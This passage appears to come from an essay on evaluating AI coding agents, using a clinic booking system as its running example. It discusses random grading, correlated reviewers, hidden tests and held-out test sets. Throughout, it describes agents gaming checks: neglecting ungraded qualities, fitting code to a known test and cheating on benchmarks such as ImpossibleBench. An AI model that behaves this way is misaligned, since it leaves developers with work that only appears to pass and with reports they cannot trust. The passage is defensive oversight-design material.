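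Acea limited the problem by covering almost everything it cared about and choosing sites at random. The same approach could work well in training. If a developer lists 136 qualities of a good booking system but always grades the same 34, the model can neglect the other 102 without lowering its score. If the developer instead draws a new 34 for each attempt, and the model cannot predict them, every quality counts towards the score on average as much as it would if all were graded. The model then gains nothing by favouring some listed qualities over others, and the developer does only a quarter of the grading. The model can still neglect qualities that nobody thought to list.

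The threat of an audit reduced missing spending on Olken's village roads because people knew about the audit and feared the result. But a model that has finished training may not adjust its work on a single job to a one-in-four chance of inspection, even if its instructions mention that chance. The clinic can still use random checks to find faults, but should not count on them to prevent faults.

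Several different checks are harder to satisfy than one. Su calculates that if each check independently catches half of all false claims, four together let through about 6%. Four reviewers based on the same model would probably miss many of the same faults, so they could let through closer to 50%. This is why Guo and colleagues did not rely on tests that the agent wrote itself.

Hidden tests, which cut cheating almost to zero in ImpossibleBench, also lose value with use. Suppose the clinic keeps its test for double booking secret, and the agent's first version fails it. If the manager explains why she is rejecting the code, the agent can write a fix for that exact test. If she gives no reason but keeps asking for new versions until one passes, that version may have passed by luck.

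Su recommends keeping some tasks whose results never affect what the agent receives. For the clinic, that would mean two sets of hidden tests. The manager would use the first set to decide whether to accept the code, then run the second and never send code back because of its results. If the two sets are equally hard and the code passes 95% of the first but 70% of the second, the agent has probably been tailoring its code to the first set.
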